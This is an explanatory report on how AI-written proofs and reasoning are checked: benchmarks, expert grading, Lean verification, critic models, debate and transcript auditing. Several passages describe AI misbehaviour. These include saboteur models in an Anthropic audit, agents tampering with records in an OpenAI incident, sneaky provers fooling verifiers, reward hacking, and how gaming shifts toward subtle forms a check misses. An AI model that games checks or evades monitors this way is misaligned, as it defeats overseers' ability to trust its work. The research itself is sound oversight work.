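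## Checking long reasoning and proofs step by step

A solver is asked for the largest root of x² = x, divides both sides by x, and answers 1. The answer is correct, but dividing by x is valid only if x is not zero, so the step loses the other root, 0. A program that compares the answer with an answer key would accept this solution, and a reviewer with only three minutes might too. The same reasoning would produce a wrong answer if the solver were asked for the smallest root.

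A correct final answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the method or rely on the argument. The obvious remedy is to check every step, but this tests only the written argument, which may not be how the model reached its answer.

### Right answers with faulty steps

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gathered solutions by twelve open-weight models to problems from four public collections, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked each solution for errors. The table covers only the solutions with a correct final answer.

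| Problem collection | Difficulty | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

Current models would probably do much better on these problems. But the rate of faulty steps behind correct answers rose with difficulty for all the models, so such steps are likely to persist on problems that are hard for the model being used.

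Many tasks have no final answer to compare. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) points out that proofs make up a large share of mathematical work in research and education, and that many of them don't end in a number or formula that a program could check.

### How step-level benchmarks work

Step-level checking means judging each step of a solution separately. First-error location is a narrower task, in which the checker names the earliest faulty step or reports that there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose the narrower task because it is often debatable whether the steps after an error count as correct. For example, if a solver calculates x = 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give wrong results.

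To build *ProcessBench*, researchers had a language model divide each solution into steps of similar size. Three experts then independently marked the first error, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The experts had reference solutions because, without these, they hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve. Even so, the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The benchmark therefore leaves out the most debatable errors, which a checker would still meet in real work. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that the researchers kept, the first three experts had agreed immediately on only 48%.

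The scoring penalises checkers that approve everything. If a is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes, the score is the harmonic mean

F = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that always approves has b = 100% and a = 0, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

Later benchmarks use longer or harder reasoning. DeltaBench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), has 1,236 samples of written reasoning averaging about 4,400 tokens. Its annotators divided each sample into sections and marked whether each section changes strategy, helps to reach the answer, or contains an error. The first two labels are useful because reasoning models often try an approach and drop it, and an error in an abandoned section may do no harm.

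*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Experts judged all 1,860 steps and counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or cited a result without justifying its use. By this standard, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

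For each checker, Pandit and colleagues report the mean m and the harmonic mean h of the share of correct steps it passed and the share of wrong steps it caught. The two shares are m ± √(m² − mh), which gives the following results.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |

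(The formula doesn't show which rate is which. The GPT-5 row assumes that it leaned towards approval, as the other models did.)

Weak checkers fail by approving nearly everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. An open-weight checker accepted this step, which human experts rejected.

False alarms could add up over a long solution, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's must be concentrated in a few solutions. Its scores on whole solutions imply that it flagged at most 19% of the correct ones. If it flagged each correct step independently with a probability of 12%, it would flag about 68% of fully correct nine-step solutions.

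Locating an error is also harder than noticing that there is one. GPT-5's average accuracy was 90% at judging whether a solution contained any error and 71% at locating the first one. Asking it for a verdict on every step, and taking the first step it rejected, raised its accuracy at locating the first error to 77%. More reasoning time helped the three models that Pandit and colleagues tested this way, but a majority vote over many quick verdicts helped little.

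### What newer models catch

The most detailed results from 2026 come from VerifierBench, part of the benchmark suite in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 888 model-written proofs for problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. If they had stopped at the first error, they could have missed a serious one that came after a trivial one.

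The checkers had to judge whether each proof was valid and explain why. Another model then compared their explanations with the experts' notes.

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
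| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

No model combined a high detection rate with few false alarms. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are invalid. At these rates, GPT-5.5 would wrongly reject 169 valid proofs, and about 8% of the proofs it approved would be invalid. Claude Opus 4.8 would wrongly reject only 29, but about 14% of the proofs it approved would be invalid.

The proofs were harder to judge than average, because Kong and colleagues removed those on which a preliminary checker gave consistent verdicts. But a check on gamed answers also has to handle mostly difficult cases, since earlier stages catch the obvious failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models that may do better.

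GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of its correct rejections. That matters if a person has to follow up on the verdict or the model has to use it to repair the proof. When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it was nearly always because it was too strict and treated conventional omissions and harmless choices of notation as real errors. Two-thirds of the invalid proofs it accepted contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and most of the rest were incomplete or referred to earlier steps incorrectly.

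Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones (correlation 0.78, on 31 problems). But they scored hardly better as checkers overall, because the best prover, GPT-5.5, also rejected many valid proofs.

Kong and colleagues trained their own checker on about 2,000 expert annotations and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting only proofs that passed every time. On 94 held-out proofs, this raised the detection rate from 77% to 85% and the false-alarm rate only from 19% to 21%. If the eight runs had made errors independently, each with a 19% false-alarm rate, they would have rejected about 81% of the valid proofs. The runs therefore mostly made the same mistakes, which kept false alarms down but also limited the gain in detection.

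Checking each step more strictly shows a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model that read whole proofs rejected eight of ten invalid ones. An agent that had to justify every step, including any outside result it relied on, rejected all ten but failed to verify three valid proofs. The underlying model lacked information about some conventions that experts in the field leave unstated. Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that the stricter method catches more.

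### How experts grade AI-written proofs

All these figures depend on expert verdicts, so it matters how experts reach them. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported the first evaluation of AI-written proofs on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. It found that the eleven reasoning models tested were far from reliable at writing rigorous proofs. Three months later, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) published more than 5,000 AI-written proofs with human verdicts. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), the judges considered 43% of them correct.

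Careful grading takes hours per proof. *Hard2Verify* needed more than 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours each, including three rounds of review. *QEDBENCH* (2026) used 48 evaluators and more than 1,000 hours. It gave each university-level problem to two experts where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Graders had to mark where each error was and give full credit to a complete proof even if it took a different route from the reference solution.

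Checking research-level proofs requires specialists. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Its first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 referees to judge 39 solutions to ten problems. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They did most of the reviewing at a two-day meeting, so if all 30 worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time.

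The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor or major revisions, or not salvageable. Fixing a gap in a proof counted as a minor revision if a mathematician in the field could do it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution rated essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

The referees often found that a solution covered routine parts in detail but skimmed the hardest step. Some solutions called that step standard, and others cited papers that did not contain the result. On a probability problem, two systems based their proofs on lemmas that they wrongly attributed to published work. The referees found a counterexample to one lemma and noticed that a slightly weaker version of the other would have settled an open conjecture, so it could hardly be a known result. A checker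 would miss errors like these if it tested only whether each step follows from the previous ones and did not look up the citations.

By October, the best systems were doing better, though on different problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the results of First Proof's third batch, again with two or three referees per solution. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, an academic system that coordinates several models, solved nine. A system based on Claude Opus 5.5 solved three and declined to answer five. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for declining a problem. Because a bad proof could lose points, systems had a reason not to bluff that they would not have had if only correct answers were counted.

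### How often graders disagree

Experts agree fairly well on whether a proof is correct, but less well on how many marks it deserves. *The Mathematician's Assistant* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading AI judges on the Open Proof Corpus, judged 85.4% of proofs correctly, close to the human baseline of 90.4%. Models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two expert graders gave the same mark to only 32.3% of 65 undergraduate answers.

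Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared people and models on the same material. They planted subtle errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad, and two experts graded each solution from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark in 58% of cases and were within one point of each other in 85%. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement and larger differences count more.

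In the main comparison of 14 models, none reached 0.70 against the expert grades, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model scored 0.53. This condition is more realistic for new research, where nobody has a reference solution. Several models also graded too generously. With one standard prompt, Kimi K2.5's grades were too high by an average of over two points out of seven.

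Human graders seem to disagree with each other for different reasons than they disagree with a model. *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87% of verdicts on solution quality, while the model agreed with each group on only 63% to 67%. When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. The model often found the same errors as the assistants but penalised them more heavily. It sometimes marked students down for using a different method from the instructor's.

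That last habit caused false alarms in another study. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained researchers checked 29 errors that an AI judge had reported and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the judge had compared a proof with a published one that proved more than the task asked for, and had treated the extra case as missing. The check did not measure how many errors the judge failed to report.

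Averages can also hide disagreement. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, GPT-5's proofs scored 82% with an AI judge and 81% with human experts. But across the benchmark's proofs, agreement between the judge and individual experts was mostly moderate (0.48 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance). An AI judge may therefore be good enough to compare models but not reliable enough to approve a particular proof.

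Using several judges brings AI grades closer to human ones. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared AI and human grades on 90 proofs. A single verdict from one model correlated with the human grades at 0.56, and the average of five verdicts from the same model correlated at 0.73. Combining different models raised the correlation above 0.8. This need not be expensive, because the best cheap open-weight judges in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) matched frontier models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1% to 10% of the cost.

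### Formal proof checking

A mathematical proof can be checked without relying on anyone's judgement of the argument if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, which makes every definition and inference explicit. A small program called the kernel tests whether each inference follows the rules of logic, so a persuasive style or the author's identity doesn't affect the result. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the stated axioms.

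The kernel would reject the faulty solution to x² = x at the division step. Lean's rule for cancelling a common factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero, and the solver can't supply one. The proof remains incomplete until the solver deals with x = 0 separately.

Formal proofs used to take people years to write, but AI models can now produce very long ones quickly. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes two from autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and more than 13 million lines. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the zeros of the zeta function. The release was about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no version of the argument that a person could read.

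Within a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the result. Volunteers had rebuilt the proof on their own machines and listed its axioms, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, which greatly reduces the risk of a bug. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument, but this check didn't require anyone to do so.

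Formal checking is especially useful for proofs that are too long for referees. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983, but one case stayed open until 2004. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, that included some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were reportedly only 99% certain it was correct, because they could not check all the computations. A project that Hales launched in 2003 removed that doubt by completing a formal version in 2014.

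### What people still have to review

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a developer asks a model to prove formally that its leap-year function is correct, and lets the model write the statement to be proved. The model could write a statement that covers only the years from 1901 to 2099. A function that only tests whether the year is divisible by four satisfies that statement, so the kernel would accept the proof even though the function is wrong for 2100.

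Even experts can get a formal statement wrong by accident. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigned one that nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. Fukui recounts that Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and that the current statement excludes the point anyway.

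Loeffler and Stoll published their work on the formal statement, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before Alpöge's proof. After the release, reviewers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem he proved was exactly the one in the library. A statement that other people wrote in advance is much safer than one the prover chose, for the same reason that hidden tests are safer than tests the model can edit.

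Human reviewers must also check for unproved assumptions. Lean lets an author declare any claim as an axiom or use a placeholder instead of a proof, but it can list the axioms and placeholders a theorem depends on. Reviewers can compare this list with Lean's three standard axioms in minutes.

An assumption can also appear as a condition in the theorem itself, where the list of axioms does not show it. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, gives an example from his attempt to prove that a certain kind of magic square does not exist. His manuscript treated a polynomial not being the square of another polynomial as the same as it never taking a square value. But t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, and at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. When he formalised the argument, he had to write the missing claim as a condition. Lean then accepted a proof that used only the standard axioms, but that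 proof shows only that no such magic square exists if the condition holds. A reader who checked the axioms but not the full statement would have thought the problem was solved.

Few informal proofs come with a formal version, so some researchers formalise only the steps that matter. *ProofGap* (2026) turns individual steps of written proofs into separate formal tasks, such as showing that the conditions for applying a rule hold. It also describes an earlier system, SAFE, that translates a model's reasoning steps into Lean and uses the results to choose between solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof in ordinary language as self-contained modules that a model can check one at a time. Both approaches could introduce errors in the rewriting, so a checker may approve a rewritten step that is correct but differs from the one in the original proof.

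### Fields without a formal checker

In science, medicine and law, whether a conclusion is right depends on facts about the world as well as logic. Fukui suggests that the nearest equivalent of a proof checker for empirical research is an analysis that others can rerun on open data. A rerun can show whether the data and code produce the published figures, but not whether a measurement captured what the researchers intended or whether a clinical judgement was wise.

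Step-level checking is still useful in these fields because it separates the parts that a program can verify from the parts that need an expert. Suppose a model recommends a drug because a trial found that it halved the risk of a stroke. A program can redo the arithmetic, and a reviewer can check that the trial exists and reports those numbers. A doctor has to judge whether the trial's participants were similar enough to this patient. In a legal argument, anyone can check that a cited judgment contains the quoted passage, but a lawyer must assess whether the precedent applies.

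Researchers have measured error detection far less often outside mathematics. DeltaBench is an exception, with 373 programming samples, 154 from physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 of general reasoning. But 562 of its samples are mathematical, and it has no category for medicine or law. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, which provides a human baseline for everyday reasoning, professionals missed many of the planted errors.

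Detection rates for mathematical proofs may well be too optimistic for fields such as medicine and law. Experts can usually settle whether a step in a proof is valid, yet *ProcessBench* still had to discard almost a third of its solutions. Doctors or lawyers may disagree about a step even after reading all the evidence, leaving no reliable label to measure the checker against.

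## Human review with AI assistance

In AI-assisted review, a model first reads the answer or transcript and either flags suspicious passages or writes a critique, which lists alleged problems and quotes the passage behind each one. A person then checks the cited evidence and decides. This can help because confirming an error can be quicker than finding it. A reviewer with only a few minutes may never think to try the leap-year function on the year 2100, but if a model suggests that test, the reviewer can run it and see the function fail within seconds.

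This arrangement can do better or worse than the model alone. Suppose a critic points out a share c of the wrong answers, the reviewer confirms a share k of those, and the reviewer independently notices a share u of the ones the critic missed. The team's detection rate is then

D = c·k + (1 − c)·u

With c = 80%, k = 90% and u = 50%, the team catches 82% of wrong answers, slightly more than the critic alone. If the reviewer relies on the critic and stops looking for other problems, u falls to zero and the team catches 72%, fewer than the critic alone. The reviewer may still be worth having because a person can also reject false claims, which the formula leaves out.

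### What critics catch and what they invent

In an early test on real programming answers, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that human raters would score highly. Raters can only judge a critique accurately if they know what is wrong with the program, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered program and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Critics trained without these altered programs did much worse.

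A second test set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating. These bugs are more natural but also easier to catch, since a person had already caught each of them.

For comparison, contractors wrote critiques without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs. Raters who did not know who wrote each critique preferred the model's in more than 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs and 63% of those on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to contractors making fewer comments, and secondarily to their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries.

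The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real problems but also included more false ones. To control this tradeoff, the system generated 28 critiques per program and picked the one with the highest sum of a reward model's score and a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues could not say which bonus size would be best for training.

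In the assisted condition, contractors started from the model's critique and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques covered serious problems more fully than those of unaided contractors and about as fully as the model's. They also contained fewer false claims than the model's critiques, but more than those of unaided contractors. The contractors therefore helped mostly by removing false claims and did little to find more problems.

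CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the comparison overstates how much a critique helps someone judge a given answer. It does suggest that a critic is useful for choosing which answers to read again. Nobody checked the new ratings independently, so the critiques may have led some reviewers to see faults that weren't there.

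The study covered only short programs, with no multi-file projects or bugs spread across many lines. People also wrote the inserted bugs, so the study doesn't measure how well a critic would do on programs that a model had learned to write to pass a test.

### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Assistance is harder to get right when the AI checker is already more accurate than the person it assists, because most of the person's changes will then be for the worse. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this case at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Crowd workers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its final rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict.

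| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, majority of people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People took over when the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, which was the case for 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided majority 71.3%, so the switch gained

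(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

This method is also limited because reviewers would not see the errors the AI made confidently. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised overall accuracy above 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of AI assistance for reviewers, with different combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. Reviewers relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. For a suspected gamed answer, the equivalent would be to show the reviewer the failing input or the relevant lines of the transcript, but not the AI judge's score.

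As the crowd workers gained practice, however, even the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A developer who measures the benefit of assistance only once, with new reviewers, may therefore overestimate how much it will help them once they have practice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which could easily be chance. Less direct help, in the form of assistance with subtasks, led to accuracy 25.1 points lower than showing the candidate answers when the model was right, and not significantly different when it was wrong.

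### Debate between models

A single critic can mislead a reviewer who knows less than it does. As a remedy, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge pick the winner. The hope is that making a false claim is risky when an opponent can expose it, so the judge only has to follow the dispute.

Results with human judges have been mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier debates helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. Without such hidden information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who simply answered the question.

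Carro and colleagues tested debate by having two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges were people without expertise in the subject, and about half of them started with a false belief about it. The researchers collected 507 judgements across five human experiments.

Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When one model argued for a single answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started from different levels, so comparing their final accuracy is fairer than comparing the changes. Even 57.6% is close to the 50% that judges would get by guessing. Combining several judges' votes after a debate raised accuracy to 65.3%. On a related question about the same topic, judges' accuracy rose from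 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether they applied what they had learned.

AI judges benefited less reliably. When not instructed to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

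*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, and a second copy of the model, the critic, stated whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved on giving the judge only the solver's defence in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while it rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic.

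In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked claims much less often after a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is more accurate than the judge and the judge verifies its claims. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. But both conditions are easy to measure before relying on a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

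Debate may be more useful during training than afterwards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth, and the model's accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions before the judge decided, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

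This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long text. No people took part, so the experiment does not show whether human judges would be less swayed by length.

### Training answers to be checkable

Another approach is to change the answer so that a weaker reader can check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. The solutions grew long, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

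To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models in alternation. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution is correct. A much larger model, the prover, then wrote solutions meant to convince the verifier. These had to be correct when the prover was in the helpful role and wrong when it was in the sneaky role. A solution that the verifier scored below average received a reward of −1. An above-average solution received a reward equal to its margin over the average if its correctness matched the role, and a penalty of the same size if it didn't. The next verifier also trained on these solutions, so it learned to recognise the tricks used in earlier rounds.

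Ideally, training achieves both completeness (the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them) and soundness (no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted). Real models only approximate this, but over several rounds, fooling the verifier took more and more training. Contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these as well as solutions from before any training, although the model now solved more problems. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, but this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

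A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool in later rounds. The method also needs problems with known answers, at least during training.

Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to Kim and Lee's summary of the result in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the model trained to be checkable got 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoided the loss by training one model to solve the problem and another, a translator, to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for their version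 of the earlier method.

The study did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily. The translator keeps the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total here, so a clearer presentation is useful only if it makes those errors easier to see.

### Finding the transcripts worth reading

A reviewer with thousands of transcripts first needs to know where to look. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how well Anthropic's audits of new models guide that search. They trained three models to openly sabotage the company's work and included two benign models for comparison. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, scored each for several kinds of concerning behaviour and wrote a summary report. One of the researchers, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours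 to identify the saboteurs.

He classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's average scores and report revealed only one of the three saboteurs. He found the evidence for the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

The automated auditor had detected the sabotage in nearly all the individual transcripts that contained it, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts. Suppose 2,000 transcripts each score 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour and another ten score 10. The ten raise the average by only 0.04 points, but sorting by score puts them first. Reviewers looking for rare gamed answers should therefore read the highest-scoring transcripts before trusting an average or a summary. A category for bizarre behaviour proved especially useful, even though it did not refer to sabotage.

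The exercise was unusually hard because the benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have been identifiable from the averages alone. More importantly, though, the exercise was made easier by the fact that these models did not hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect, since no single transcript would prove it. One auditor and five models are also too few to estimate a detection rate.

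### A review too large to read

A much larger review took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read one transcript of two million tokens.

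They therefore delegated most of the reading to AI analysts based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour. In each sweep, the model read every part of every transcript and listed relevant entries with an explanation and an importance rating from 1 to 5. An analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of others, looked up the context and wrote a report. The investigators read selected passages themselves, mostly ones an analyst had suggested.

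This used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That comes to roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits paid for analysing other records. Hall and Thompson say OpenAI had to raise the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Some of the analysts' work was easy to verify. To check whether the transcript collection was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from a separate record and had an analyst search for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. The investigators also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and they tested their method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds.

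Judgements about behaviour were much harder to spot-check. Short extracts often made no sense without a lot of context. The analysts' own reports ran to more than a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators had little or no time to use the final analysis.

Some of the errors they found had gone unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. An early sweep for deception missed a way of falsifying records, and a later sweep aimed specifically at tampering led to the discovery of at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of it. A sweep may therefore find nothing only because its instructions were too general.

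The analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review, which could also make their reports misleading. Wijk and colleagues describe one write-up in which an analyst failed to make clear that an action was plainly deceptive. A reviewer who checks only whether the quoted passage exists would miss this kind of error, because the distortion is in the description and the choice of passages. GPT-5.6 Sol had also produced some of the transcripts under review, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they saw no instance of this.

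They believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written more useful reports. But without AI, they could not have carried out a similar investigation in the time they had.

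## How checks weaken when models train against them or recognise them

A detection rate measures how well a check worked on one set of answers from particular models, and it can fall later even if the check stays the same. If developers use the check's verdicts in training, the model learns to write answers that pass. A model that can recognise a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use, so the check finds less gaming than users will encounter.

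### Training on a check's verdicts

Once a check's verdict affects the reward, training favours any answer that passes, whether it is honest or gamed in a way the check misses. Suppose a model produces 100 gamed answers, 90 of a crude kind that the check always flags and 10 of a subtle kind that it always misses. The detection rate is 90%. Training on the verdicts makes the crude answers rarer and the subtle ones more common. If the model later produces 10 crude answers and 80 subtle ones, the detection rate drops to 11%. Flags have then fallen by 89%, but gamed answers have fallen by only 10%.

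When a check flags an answer, developers can respond in three ways. They can reduce the answer's reward, which discourages similar answers but also gives the model the most information about what the check detects. They can drop the answer from training, so that the model learns nothing from it. Or they can use the check only to measure how much gaming occurs, without changing training. Training then gives the model no incentive to adapt to the check, but nothing discourages gaming either.

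### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

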